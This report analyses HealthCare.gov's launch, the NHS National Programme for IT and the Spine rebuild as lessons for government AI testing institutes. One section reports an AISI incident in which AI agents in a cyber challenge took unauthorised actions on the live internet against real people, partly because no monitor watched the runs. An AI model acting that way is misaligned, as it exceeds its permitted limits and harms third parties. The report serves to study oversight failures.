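CMS divided the work among 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to *Federal Marketplace*, the HHS Office of Inspector General's review of how the agency planned its purchases. CMS placed 55 of the 60 as orders under existing contracts, which was quicker than holding an open competition. Only 16 companies were eligible to bid for the core software. Four did, and CMS judged only CGI's proposal technically acceptable.

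With so many suppliers, the project needed a systems integrator. An adviser recommended hiring one, and officials discussed the idea several times, but CMS's technical leaders thought the agency was already doing that job. CMS had coordinated its own contractors on earlier projects, but this one was larger and more complex, few CMS staff had the necessary experience, and the agency's leaders never specified what the role involved.

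QSSI's misunderstanding about the login system shows the effect of this gap, because an integrator would have had to know which visitors passed through which system. The gap also cost money. CGI told GAO that one of its largest unexpected expenses came when CMS told it to buy about $60 million of hardware and software that another contractor was supposed to provide. The purchase exceeded the original value of CGI's entire order.

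The lack of an integrator also slowed the first repairs. CGI and QSSI ran separate command centres in Virginia and Maryland. Each contractor could monitor only its own system, and nobody could monitor the whole site. An engineer who later came to help recalled that the team often learned from CNN whether the site was working.

### Why the government paid for the mistakes

Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier promises a result for an agreed sum and loses money if the work costs more than expected. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs even if the supplier never finishes the job, and usually pays a fee as well. CGI had a "cost-plus-fixed-fee" contract, a type of cost-reimbursement contract in which the two sides negotiate the fee in advance.

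CGI's order was initially worth $55.7 million, including a fee of about $3.4 million, and had grown to more than $209 million by February 2014. Although the fee was nominally fixed, CMS negotiated an additional fee each time it added to the cost of the work, and the total fee CGI could earn nearly quadrupled to over $13.2 million. CMS refused to pay only about $267,000 of it. Officials said they could reduce the fee only for time spent redoing faulty work, which was hard to separate from the rest of CGI's work. CMS still had to pay the costs of the rework itself.

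GAO thought that this type of contract may have been a reasonable choice. A company can hardly name a fixed price for a system when its customer has not decided what the system must do. But a contract that gives the supplier little reason to save money needs close supervision, and CMS did not provide it:

- The contract required a plan for checking the quality of CGI's work. Officials were unsure whether they had ever received it, and staff found a copy only in June 2014.
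- CMS staff without the authority to do so approved extra spending about 40 times, for a total of more than $30 million.
- CGI's monthly reports left out how fast it was spending its budget. Nobody at CMS asked about this until a new supervisor took over in autumn 2012, a year into the work.

The problem went beyond CGI. A later inspector general's audit examined 20 contracts with eight companies, together worth $605 million. It found that CMS's management errors had let some delays go unnoticed and had added unauthorised costs, according to Healthcare Dive.

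The HHS Office of Inspector General's *An Overview of 60 Contracts That Contributed to the Development and Operation* (2014) lists 26 fixed-price contracts, but they accounted for only about 15% of the money that CMS had committed to the marketplace. The biggest and least certain jobs were mostly done under other types of contract.

Performance incentives can make a supplier more careful, but they cannot keep costs down if the customer keeps asking for more. In January 2014 CMS hired Accenture to replace CGI, under a contract that tied part of the fee to performance. The contract's cost rose from an estimated $91 million to more than $175 million by June, as CMS added new requirements and improvements.

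By March 2014, CMS had committed $840 million to the site and its supporting systems, and federal agencies together had committed about $946 million. The inspector general's overview also gives a figure of $1.7 billion, which is what officials originally expected the 60 contracts to be worth over their full terms. Some of those contracts also served other programmes.

### Unfinished tests and ignored warnings

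By August 2013 CMS and its contractors knew they would not finish testing before the launch. They never completed an end-to-end test, in which testers go through the whole process as a customer would, because the parts arrived too late. Problems had already appeared in July, when CGI missed the deadline for a fairly simple tool that would let people create accounts early, and CMS staff found 105 defects in it. About a month before the launch, CMS asked for a live demonstration of the application form, and CGI showed pictures of the software instead. CGI then gave two successful live demonstrations in the following weeks.

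On 26 September CMS technical officials discovered that the site could handle far fewer users than planned. They asked Terremark, the company that supplied most of its computing capacity, to double that capacity within 72 hours. Terremark more than doubled it, and a technical official told the head of CMS that capacity was no longer a critical problem. Security testing was also incomplete, so on 27 September the head of CMS signed a temporary authorisation that allowed the core software to run for six months while the tests continued.

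CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. Many came from outside reviewers who correctly predicted what would go wrong. The firm TurningPoint Global Solutions wrote 11 technical reports, and in April 2013 it listed poor capacity planning among the ten greatest risks. CMS showed these reports only to technical staff. The consulting firm McKinsey also reviewed the project for the HHS secretary. The outside reviews repeatedly advised putting one person in charge, but only senior officials saw McKinsey's recommendations. The project's most senior technical official said the technical staff did not know about them.

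Better circulation of the reports might not have been enough. In 2012 a technical adviser sent the head of CMS and other leaders six reports that described the problems in detail. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that people at CMS had become so used to bad news that it no longer alarmed them. Some technical staff stopped reporting problems because they expected to fix them in time. CGI mentioned delays in its weekly reports from February 2012, but its managers did not raise them with anyone above their usual contacts, which they later regretted.

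CMS's eventual response was half-hearted. Early in 2013 it put its chief operating officer in charge of the project, but it didn't announce the appointment, define the job, or relieve the officer of any usual duties. In August contracting officials sent CGI a letter threatening to withhold part of its fee, but they withdrew the letter a day later because the chief operating officer preferred to cooperate with CGI until the launch.

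These warnings are relevant to the proposals for private AI testers. TurningPoint, an independent private reviewer, found serious faults months before the launch. Its reports changed little because no decision depended on them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency referrals would partly avoid this problem, but officials would still have to understand a warning and be willing to act on it.

### How the site recovered

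The repair began during a federal government shutdown, which started on the morning of the launch because Congress had not passed funding. For 16 days, the offices responsible for the marketplace had only about a third of their staff. On 22 October, HHS announced that an experienced federal manager would oversee the repair. Meanwhile, the US chief technology officer recruited several engineers and executives from leading technology companies to work alongside the staff of CMS and its contractors.

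The new team first needed to find out what was happening, so CMS bought tools to monitor traffic, capacity and errors across the whole site. It moved the work to a single command centre at QSSI's offices in Maryland and hired QSSI as systems integrator, the role that had been missing. Policy officials worked with the engineers and could explain what the software was supposed to do in a particular case. Managers assigned people tasks by skill, whether they worked for CMS or a contractor. The board that approved changes, which had often cancelled its meetings, began to meet every day.

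The leaders also chose to fix the existing code because rewriting it would have taken too long. QSSI worked on the login system while CGI built a substitute in case QSSI failed. CMS postponed the small business marketplace again, this time by a year. The site began putting some visitors in an online "waiting room" when too many arrived at once, and offered to email them when there was space.

The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% of the time by the end of the month. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrolment season in the spring.

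Contractors still did much of the work. QSSI, whose login system had caused the first breakdown, coordinated the others. CGI's programmers helped correct their own code, and CGI kept its lead role until the end of February 2014, when Accenture took over. CMS added more than $708,000 to CGI's order to pay for industry experts to assess the system. CGI told GAO that it could improve the software quickly after October because CMS was changing its requirements less. CGI had an interest in this explanation, but it fits what happened with the data hub.

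The recovery was also less complete than it looked to customers. By February 2014, CGI had finished only one of the three main parts of the core software. The part that handled payments to insurers did not work yet, so CMS used a manual process. Auditors found that CMS could not confirm whether individual payments were correct. CMS did not move most insurers to an automated system until January 2016.

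CMS also hired separate groups of developers to build a new login system, application form and plan comparison tool for the site. The new application form went into use in September 2014 for people allowed to enrol outside the normal season, which let the developers test it on a small scale. In November it became the form for all new customers. The repair effort also led to the creation of the US Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the federal government.

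The new login system took longer. It was not ready in late summer, so staff and contractors adapted part of EIDM to serve HealthCare.gov alone until the new system took over in February and March 2015. The typical login time fell from about 18 seconds in the first season to about 3 in the second. Most of that improvement must have come from the adapted version of EIDM, because the second season ended in mid-February, before the new system had fully taken over.

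Good management probably helped the second season as much as new software did. Managers began planning it the day after the first season closed, and in a three-day meeting they cut about half of the features their colleagues had requested. They also banned code changes after 7 October 2014, except to fix problems found in testing. The site had no system outages that season and could now handle 250,000 simultaneous users, as many as had overwhelmed it on its first day.

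### Too little skill, or no one in charge?

One reading of this history is that CMS had too few people who understood software. Its choice of database is good evidence for this. In January 2012 CMS told CGI to use MarkLogic's database, although few people at either organisation had experience with it and CGI had warned that this could cause delays. CGI had trouble with it throughout the project. A lack of skill would also explain why CMS thought it could act as its own systems integrator, and why senior officials did not realise how little of the site worked. This reading fits Pahlka's argument that government treated software as something to buy without understanding it.

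But CMS had more skilled people than it used. Its chief technology officer, its chief information officer and most of its information services office were not involved in the project. Only 51 CMS staff worked on the marketplace until August 2013, when the agency suddenly found 60 more elsewhere in the organisation. Government staff had also built the first version of HealthCare.gov, which only displayed information about plans, in 2010. A small team of technical experts from HHS and the White House made it in three months for about $17 million, and it ran smoothly. Staff later said that this much easier project had made the full site look less difficult than it was.

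The HHS Office of Inspector General calls the absence of clear leadership the most critical failure. When its investigators asked who had led the project, staff named four divisions of CMS, and several named jobs that nobody held at the time. The lack of clear leadership explains why policy decisions took so long, why nobody appointed an integrator, why accurate warnings had so little effect and why CMS left out so many of its own experts.

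Poor leadership is easy to blame after a project has failed, however, and the investigators did not compare HealthCare.gov with projects that succeeded without a clear leader. The data hub may have been such a project. CMS gave the hub no more leadership than it gave the rest of HealthCare.gov, but the hub's requirements were clearer and its task was easier. A lack of leadership also does not explain why CGI's code was so inefficient, or why QSSI used the MarkLogic database on the hub without similar trouble. CMS staff said that QSSI had hired enough MarkLogic specialists and CGI had not.

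The repair does not show which explanation is right, because it brought in strong leaders and expert engineers at almost the same time. The two explanations also depend on each other. A powerful leader without engineers would have had to trust CGI's account of its progress, and the engineers who knew about the faults lacked the authority to delay the launch. Together, the explanations support a limited version of the in-house view, which is that a government needs enough experts of its own to define the work, connect the parts and judge the results, and someone in charge who listens to them. The case does not show that government employees must do all the technical work, since contractors did much of the repair.

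The HealthCare.gov case supports the reform-first view less than one might expect. CMS had used a faster route for buying software, and the HHS office that started the project had special authority to hire people quickly. Many of the worst mistakes, such as approving extra work without authority or failing to write the required acquisition strategy, broke purchasing rules. In its review of contract planning, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended fewer exceptions to the planning rules. The rules also did some harm, because some CMS staff were afraid of breaking them and kept contractors out of meetings. Keeping staff was a bigger problem than hiring them quickly. Two-thirds of the senior posts in the division responsible for marketplace policy were vacant at some point between 2011 and 2015, and seven different people held one of them.

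HealthCare.gov supports the private-testing view least, because a government that licensed private AI testers would have to supervise companies and act on warnings better than CMS did.

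## The NHS National Programme for IT: what was bought and what was delivered

England's National Programme for IT did far worse than HealthCare.gov, even though it had a forceful leader and its contracts withheld payment until a system was in use. HealthCare.gov lacked a clear leader, and its main contracts made the government pay for suppliers' mistakes. The National Programme began in 2002 to give every patient an electronic record that hospitals, family doctors (GPs) and community services could share. By March 2011 it had cost £6.4 billion, and that September ministers announced they would dismantle it.

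Two public bodies followed the programme closely: the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials about the NAO's findings. The most detailed record of what the suppliers delivered is the NAO's report *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). A University of Cambridge case history with the same title, by Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues (2014), explains how officials came to sign the contracts. It relies partly on interviews with critics of the programme and is harsher than the NAO's report.

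### One supplier for each region

Hospitals in England belong to trusts, public bodies that largely run their own affairs and used to buy their own computers. A 1998 strategy let them continue to do so within national standards, but many trusts had more urgent targets and invested little. In February 2002 the prime minister, Tony Blair, held a seminar in Downing Street with ministers, officials and representatives of Microsoft and Cisco. It lasted an hour and a half, and nobody took minutes. Blair had wanted a timetable of two years, and Sir John Pattison, the health official who first led the programme, accepted one of two years and nine months.

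The plan the Department of Health published in June still seemed to let trusts choose their own systems, but Pattison thought the programme was too big for that. The Department instead divided England into five regions and looked for one company in each to provide the software, install it in trusts and connect it to national services. In 2003 and 2004 the Department signed five ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion in total. Accenture won two regions, while BT, Fujitsu and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) won one each.

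There was a serious case for this design. The government complained that the systems that trusts had bought separately did not work together, and larger contracts gave it more bargaining power. According to Campion-Awwad and colleagues, the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006) put the saving on prices at £4.5 billion. But the competition was narrower than it looked, because the eight shortlisted companies each relied on one of three software makers.

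The trusts had little power under this arrangement. They had to train their staff, change how they worked and confirm that each system met their requirements, but they had no contract with the suppliers. Derek Wanless, a banker, had recommended a more central approach in a review of NHS funding. Sean Brennan, who wrote a book about the programme, objected that a bank's branches all work in much the same way and use the same data, whereas every hospital is different.

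### Contracts signed before the needs were settled

In July 2002 a government review of the plan called its purchasing timetable "hyper-ambitious" and advised that the programme was not ready to start buying. That same month the Department published a draft specification for the patient record, much of it assembled from documents written for earlier purchases. It gave people until the end of August to comment, which officials later admitted was too little time.

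Richard Granger, a former management consultant, took charge of the purchasing in September and finished it quickly. Bidders for the regional contracts received the final specification in May 2003 and had to respond by the end of June. The Department had announced almost all the winners by December. A later appraisal found that the Department's staff had written the specification without first analysing and setting out what users needed.

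Two of the people responsible for consulting doctors objected, and both left. Anthony Nowlan, whom Pattison had recruited to involve health professionals, warned in the first half of 2003 that the programme was putting speed ahead of proper checks. The programme ended his secondment in June. Professor Peter Hutton, the most senior clinical adviser, wrote to the head of the NHS in March 2004 that the NHS might have bought a product that would not meet its goals. He resigned within three weeks, after being asked to consider his position.

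Lorenzo, a records system from the software company iSoft, was the product in greatest trouble. Three of the five regions depended on it. A consultant who worked for several trusts told MPs that the buyers had chosen it from paper descriptions, with few demonstrations of even a prototype. In its 2005 annual report, iSoft stated that Lorenzo had been available since early 2004. According to a press report cited by Campion-Awwad and colleagues, Lorenzo had 24 users in 2008.

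### Making the suppliers carry the risk

Granger's contracts transferred risk to the suppliers. Each supplier funded the development and installation of its system, and the Department paid only after a trust had confirmed that the system worked, so delay would cost the supplier money. Granger compared managing contractors to driving a team of huskies, in which the driver shoots a lame dog and feeds it to the others. He warned that any company that walked away could owe up to half the value of its contract.

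These terms protected public money for a while. By March 2011 the Department had paid the suppliers of care records systems £1.8 billion of an expected £4.7 billion. In early 2006 Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses. But the rule was less strict than it sounded, because the programme also paid suppliers in advance. It had made £639 million of these payments by December 2006, and CSC received a further £200 million in advance in 2011.

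Accenture left the programme soon after announcing its losses. On Granger's terms it might have owed about £1 billion, but it paid £63 million. Campion-Awwad and colleagues think the Department accepted less because it feared a long court case and damage to its relations with other large consultancies. CSC took over Accenture's two regions, which gave it three of the five, all waiting for Lorenzo.

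In the South, Fujitsu and the Department disagreed about what the original contract required. Fujitsu was installing Millennium, a hospital system from the American company Cerner, and wanted more money for what it called new requirements. The Department replied that most of these were repairs needed to make the system fit for use. The dispute was hard to settle because the contract had been signed before the customer had decided what it needed. After ten months of talks, the Department terminated the contract in May 2008.

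The NHS still depended on Fujitsu after the contract ended, because eight hospital trusts were already using Millennium and switching it off would have endangered patients. The Department had paid Fujitsu £71 million by the time the contract ended. It then paid another £80 million to keep the system running for the 12 months before BT took over, because Fujitsu no longer had to honour its old prices and doubled its charge.

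BT was the only remaining supplier with experience of Millennium, so the Department had no market price to compare with its offer. Consultants helped negotiate £40 million off BT's first price for the existing sites, though later changes added some of that back. Three new hospital systems in the South cost on average 47% more than the same system in London, or 22% more after a rebate. BT said it was delivering the southern systems differently. The legal dispute with Fujitsu had cost the Department £31.5 million in fees by 2013, when arbitration was still going on.

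The contracts also bound the government. The Public Accounts Committee's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) warned that taxpayers might have to pay suppliers even if trusts refused the systems. By 2011 the Department wanted to renegotiate with CSC, which had repeatedly missed its deadlines. But the committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) explains that the Department could not find the 160 willing trusts it had promised for Lorenzo. The Department expected to pay CSC about £2.2 billion even though only 22 trusts were likely to take the system. The original contracts, for 220 trusts, had been worth £3.1 billion.

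### How many systems arrived

The programme was supposed to give every trust a basic system by the end of 2007 and a complete one by 2010. The NAO's figures show that delivery was still far short of this in March 2011, especially at acute trusts, which run general hospitals.

| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems still under contract in March 2011 | Systems delivered by March 2011 |
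|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acute trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Only 19 of the acute trusts in the original contracts (11%) had a system, and two of those had installed theirs before the programme took them over. The table leaves out 40 older systems that CSC supplied to acute and mental health trusts as a stopgap, which did less than the contract required.

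Even the delivered systems were incomplete. The suppliers had planned to release the software in stages, starting with administrative tasks such as booking appointments and adding most of the features for doctors and nurses later. No acute trust in London had the third and final release of Millennium. In November 2009, the Department counted 84 defects in Millennium against a limit of 30, and 3,128 in Lorenzo against a limit of 700.

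In January 2011 the auditors began asking how much of the promised software the trusts had. In May the Department told them that 91% of the acute system's functions in London and the South had been shown to work. It counted a function as finished once it worked in one ward of one organisation. The auditors thought this answer risked being too optimistic.

The Department cut the number of systems by much more than it cut the cost. BT's London contract fell from 31 acute trusts to 15 and lost the ambulance service and more than 1,200 GP practices, but its price dropped only 7%, from £1,021 million to £948 million. This was partly because trusts could now have systems adapted to their own needs, which were more useful but cost more. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records had not been value for money. In its 2008 progress report, *The National Programme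 for IT in the NHS*, it had still considered the original vision feasible.

### Why the published costs differ

Published totals for the programme range from about £6 billion to £12.7 billion, mainly because they cover different costs. The original budget of about £6 billion covered the major contracts. The NAO's 2008 estimate of £12.7 billion also included local NHS bodies' spending on installing and running the systems, and the cost of managing the programme. The 2011 estimate fell to £11.4 billion because the Department was buying less and hoped to save £500 million on the CSC contract, though CSC had not yet agreed to the saving. The Department's 2013 total of £9.8 billion excluded the future costs of Lorenzo and of the dispute with Fujitsu.

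Inflation causes further confusion. BT's contract for the South appears in the same audit as £454 million in 2004-05 prices and £546 million in 2009-10 prices.

The Department estimated that the programme had produced £3.7 billion of benefits by March 2012, about half of what it had cost by then. It forecast £10.7 billion in total, £900 million more than the official cost. This surplus was doubtful because two-thirds of the benefits had still to arrive, including 98% of those from the care records systems in London and the South. The Lorenzo costs missing from the official figure could also cancel out much of the surplus. The Department expected to pay £572 million for that system, although it had presumably spent some of this already.

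The benefits are also harder to measure than the costs. They include savings in money and staff time, as well as gains such as patients spending less time chasing referrals. Nobody had made a full record of how the NHS was performing when the programme began, so there was little to compare the results with.

### The network, the X-rays and the booking service

Several national services worked. By 2011 every NHS site had a broadband connection through the N3 network, and hospitals had replaced X-ray film with digital images that staff could view on any suitable screen. The Department reported that the share of X-rays interpreted within 48 hours had risen from 40% to 75%.

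The success of the X-ray system is the more informative of the two because the same regional suppliers were also responsible for the care records. Supplier incompetence therefore cannot fully explain why the care records failed. Unlike the care records, the X-ray system did one well-defined job. Plans for it existed before the programme began, and officials added it after discussions with health professionals.

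The electronic booking service shows that installing software was not enough. It was ready for use in nearly all acute trusts and GP practices, but only about 52% of first outpatient referrals went through it, compared with the 90% the Department had expected. A care records system requires much larger changes because it affects how doctors write notes, order tests and prescribe drugs. *Making IT work*, a later review of technology in English healthcare, describes this as a change in how people work that needs long-term involvement from front-line staff.

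Another national service, the Spine, connects the computer systems of hospitals, GPs and pharmacies. It holds patients' basic details and carries electronic prescriptions. BT built it, and by 2011 the whole NHS relied on it. *Spine2 live in summer 2014* (Digital Health, 2013) puts the Spine's lifetime cost at £1.1 billion and its forecast benefits at a little over £550 million. The Department replied that it had never expected infrastructure to pay for itself directly. Campion-Awwad and colleagues make the fairer objection that these national services were a sideline, because about two-thirds of the programme's cost was for local care records.

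### Rebuilding the Spine under public control

As BT's contract for the Spine neared its end, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the public body that had inherited the service, decided to take charge of a new version itself rather than buy a replacement in the usual way. Andrew Meyer, a senior HSCIC manager, gave the reasons in UKAuthority's *Taking NHS Spine in house and open source*. The Spine had changed so much in ten years that HSCIC had no clear description of it to give a supplier as a specification, but its own staff knew how the services should work. Government policy had also turned against IT contracts worth more than £100 million.

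HSCIC still needed outside programmers. It held a competition on G-Cloud, the government's online catalogue of cloud services, and hired BJSS, a Leeds consultancy, to do most of the development. The core project had a team of 65, and Meyer said a visitor to the office could not tell the civil servants from the contractors. A second team of the same size worked with another company, Mastek, on a related records service. Both teams used open-source software, whose code anyone may read and modify. The Conversation's *Small firms and open source software put spine back into NHS* points out that this makes it easier to replace a supplier, because other companies can take over the code.

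The work took about 18 months, according to HSCIC. HSCIC first planned to launch in December 2013, but it postponed the launch to the following summer and used the extra time for testing with the companies whose software had to connect to the Spine. Staff from HSCIC and BT wrote a plan for the switch in ten-minute steps and began rehearsing it a couple of months ahead. The first version of the plan would have taken the Spine offline for 24 hours, but they cut that to five minutes. The new system went live over a holiday weekend in August 2014.

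Running costs fell by £21 million in the first year. Response times fell by almost 90%, according to Building Better Healthcare's *NHS national IT system marks first birthday with £21m saving* (2015). HSCIC could change the system every week, whereas BT's version had gone nine to twelve months between changes. Most of these results come from HSCIC itself. Its published saving covers only running costs, and without the cost of building the new Spine, we cannot calculate how soon the project paid for itself.

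Civil servants and outside suppliers both worked on the new Spine, although HSCIC called it "built and run here" in its accounts for 2014-15. HSCIC's chief operating officer told Digital Health, in *NHS Spine 2 managed entirely in-house* (2016), that it was using several smaller suppliers to avoid depending on one. BJSS was still working on the Spine more than a decade after the project began. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, records an £18 million agreement with the company for the four years to September 2025. The agreement covered running, maintaining and developing the core of the Spine, according to UKAuthority's *NHS England reveals agreement with BJSS for DevOps work on NHS Spine*.

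The rebuild is good evidence that the same part of government can do better with a different method. BJSS (2013) dates its first work on the new Spine to June 2012, when its client was Connecting for Health, the agency that had run the National Programme. But the second Spine was also an easier task than the first, because its builders could study a working service and hospitals did not have to change how they treated patients.

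### Would better contracts have saved the programme?

The National Programme failed even though Granger ran it for more than five years with contracts that punished delay, which suggests that neither a strong leader nor a strict contract is enough. As with HealthCare.gov, politicians set the timetable, programmers started before the customer had decided what it wanted, and warnings from informed people changed little. Both customers also struggled to judge what they were getting. In 2011, the Department could not tell the auditors what it had paid for each care records system.

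Strict contracts limited the losses. If the Department had agreed to reimburse costs, as the American government did with CGI, it would probably have paid for years of unsuccessful work on Lorenzo. But the contracts could not make the software work or make hospitals want it. The NHS still had to bear the risk that patients would be harmed if a supplier stopped work, which gave the remaining suppliers a strong position in every later negotiation.

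Those who argue for better contracts are largely right that the programme's were too big, too long and full of promises that the government could not keep. Richard Bacon, a member of the Public Accounts Committee, blamed a "systemic failure in the government's ability to contract", and smaller contracts did work better for the Spine. But only an intelligent customer can write a good contract, and its experts must also be free to postpone the purchase. Better contracts may therefore result from in-house capacity, but they are a poor substitute for it.

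This is the strongest support in the IT record for the in-house view, although HSCIC's staff shared the work with contractors throughout. The reform-first view gets less support. Purchasing rules did not stop the Department from signing about £5 billion of contracts within two years of the Downing Street seminar, and a slower purchase would probably have been better. Currie (2014) followed the programme for a decade in *Translating Health IT Policy into Practice in the UK National Health Service* and partly blames continual changes in health policy, which neither contracts nor skilled staff could have prevented.

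The departures of Accenture and Fujitsu point to a risk in relying on licensed private companies to test AI. If only two or three companies can test frontier models, just as only a few could supply hospital records, revoking one company's licence could leave some models without a tester or give the remaining companies more power over the government.

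## Is a testing institute like an IT project?

A testing institute belongs to many reference classes, and the argument from failed IT projects is based on only one of them. AISI is a government technology project, a new public body, a laboratory and a unit that examines private companies, and each of these classes has its own failure rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

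No formula determines which class of past cases to compare a new institute with. Existing AI testing institutes are the most similar, but there are few examples because governments have run them for only three years. A broader class would supply thousands of examples, but most would have little in common with the new institute. One sensible approach is to ask why the members of a class fail, and then check whether the new institute shares that cause.

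### How often IT projects go badly wrong

The best-known figures come from the Standish Group, a consultancy whose 1994 CHAOS report counted only 16% of software projects as successes. To succeed, a project had to finish on time and on budget with every feature first planned. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) objected in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* that this definition mostly measures how accurate the first forecast was. A manager who doubles every estimate will have many "successes", and a useful system that costs slightly more than planned will be excluded.

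In their 2011 article *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Oxford researchers Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 IT projects, which cost $167 million on average. The average overrun was only 27%, but a sixth of the projects cost, on average, three times their budgets.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger sample of 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. Most were small, with a median budget of $0.7 million. The paper has both an estimate and a final cost for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects went far over budget. One with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. An *Author's clarification* (2023) counts 1,870 projects that ran over budget (40%) and 495 that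 cost more than twice the estimate (11%). By comparison, Percival's *When IT projects go wild* summarises research in which 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games went over budget.

The IT overruns follow a power law, so extreme cases are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Among the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is roughly (*x*/2)^−1.3, so each doubling of *x* leaves about 40% of the projects. The formula predicts that about 200 of the 495 cost more than four times their estimate and about 60 cost more than ten times. The actual number above ten times was higher.

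Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that links between components cause the extreme cases. They simulated a system of 300 components, about half of which had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed its overrun to the components connected to it, which passed it on in turn. The total costs roughly followed a power law. The simulation shows only that links could produce the pattern, partly because it assumes that every overrun passes on at full size. Still, the explanation fits HealthCare.gov, where a faulty login system kept visitors from everything behind it.

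Public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average, compared with 1.4 times for private ones. But the medians were almost equal, and federal agencies and companies did not differ significantly in their pattern of extreme overruns. The comparison also favors companies, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share their records, and those were probably the better-run ones, whereas federal agencies had to release theirs under freedom of information law. The data therefore support the claim that governments often fail at technology, but give little reason to think that companies fail much less.

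The sample leaves out cancelled projects, so it would miss a programme like the NHS one, which ministers dismantled. It also covers costs but not whether the finished systems worked.

### Contracts, deadlines and users

A testing institute lacks most of the features that made HealthCare.gov and the NHS programme so risky. No supplier delivers a finished institute under one large contract. AISI has been allocated £240 million over four years, enough for a big IT project, but its staff write much of their own software and can drop a bad test while keeping the good ones. The NHS could not leave its regional contracts as cheaply.

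HealthCare.gov had to serve 36 states on its first morning, whereas AISI could start small. According to its list of publications, AISI released its first technical results in May 2024, six months after it opened, when its technical team had just over 30 researchers. Testers do face deadlines, because companies choose when to release their models. But testers who run out of time can still report on the dangers they have examined, while an insurance website that can check a visitor's income but not their identity is useless.

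An institute also has few links to old systems and few direct users. It has no equivalent of the tax and immigration databases that HealthCare.gov checked for each visitor. Its findings go mainly to a few companies and government departments, and outside researchers can run its free software on their own machines, so a surge of users would not crash its systems. An evaluation can also be useful without thousands of doctors having to change how they work.

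The institutes differ in how much policy complexity they face. HealthCare.gov's programmers had to turn unfinished regulations into code. AISI and CAISI enforce no law, so they can pick questions they know how to test. The EU AI Office has less freedom, because its evaluations may have to support a legal decision to restrict a model.

The last difference is less reassuring: a testing institute largely judges its own success, because it designs its own tests, runs them and interprets the results. In the IT projects, outsiders could judge for themselves. Customers could tell whether HealthCare.gov worked, and hospitals could refuse the NHS systems.

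### Secure computing and other shared weaknesses

A testing institute resembles an IT project in some respects. The US government has even funded AI testing as an IT project. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for IT upgrades at other agencies, also supports the work at NIST, the US measurement laboratory, described in the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*.

Secure computing is the clearest overlap. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists causes that an auditor of IT projects would recognise:

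- Some of the task instructions were wrong, and led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
- Nobody had built a monitor to watch the tests as they ran. A general security alarm caught the activity three days after it began.
- AISI had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. It stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. A shared computing platform is thus the part of an institute most like HealthCare.gov's login system, because a fault in either can interrupt much other work.

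The incident also shows the danger of growing under pressure. AISI's technical staff have roughly tripled since May 2024, to more than 100, while the models they test have become far more capable. An institute in that position can easily keep a safety rule that made sense two years earlier but no longer does.

A ministry buying an IT system and an institute testing an AI model both have to judge a company's claims about a product that the company understands better. Testers can run the product themselves, which puts them in a better position than the officials who oversaw HealthCare.gov, but they need the kind of expertise those officials lacked.

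### NIST's tests of face recognition

Supporters of the wrong-comparison view can point to NIST's long-running public tests of face recognition software. NIST first compared commercial products in 2000 and has accepted new ones continuously since 2017. A developer sends NIST a finished program in a standard format, and NIST runs it on its own computers using photographs the developer has never seen, such as visa and police photographs. Because NIST knows which photographs show the same person, it can count how often the program misses a true match and how often it accepts a false one. It publishes the error rates of each named product.

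Developers take part voluntarily because buyers, including government agencies, consult the results, so a good score helps sell the product. The arrangement also does not require a large custom-built system, since the companies bring the software and NIST supplies the photographs, computers and scoring.

In July 2026 NIST opened a platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies a similar method to a wider range of models. According to NIST (2026), an organisation with private data, such as a genomics laboratory, can submit a dataset and a task to learn how well leading models perform, and a developer can submit a model to see how it compares with rivals on the same data. NIST keeps the data secret so that no developer can train a model on the answers, and publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

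AITE started cautiously, with three image-analysis tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to add hundreds of tests over four phases, and says the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. This is nearly the opposite of HealthCare.gov's launch, but AITE is only a few months old, so it is too early to call it a success.

Face recognition is easier to test than dangerous abilities because NIST knows the correct answers. Nobody has a complete list of the ways criminals might use a frontier model, so testers cannot calculate what share their tests would catch. Even for ordinary tasks, NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data. Developers' incentives also differ, since a low error rate helps sell face recognition software, while a government finding that a chatbot could help an attacker would attract few customers.

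### One institute, three forecasts

A worked example shows how much the estimated risk of failure depends on the reference class. Here, an IT project fails seriously if the government cancels it or it costs more than twice its budget. A measurement programme fails seriously if the government closes it or its findings are too unreliable to use. The only measured number in the table is the 11% of completed IT projects that more than doubled in cost, and the others rest on assumptions.

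| Reference class | Cancelled or closed | Survived but failed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large IT projects | 15% (assumed) | 11% of the other 85%, or 9% | 24% |
| Small IT projects | 5% (assumed) | 11% of the other 95%, or 10% | 15% |
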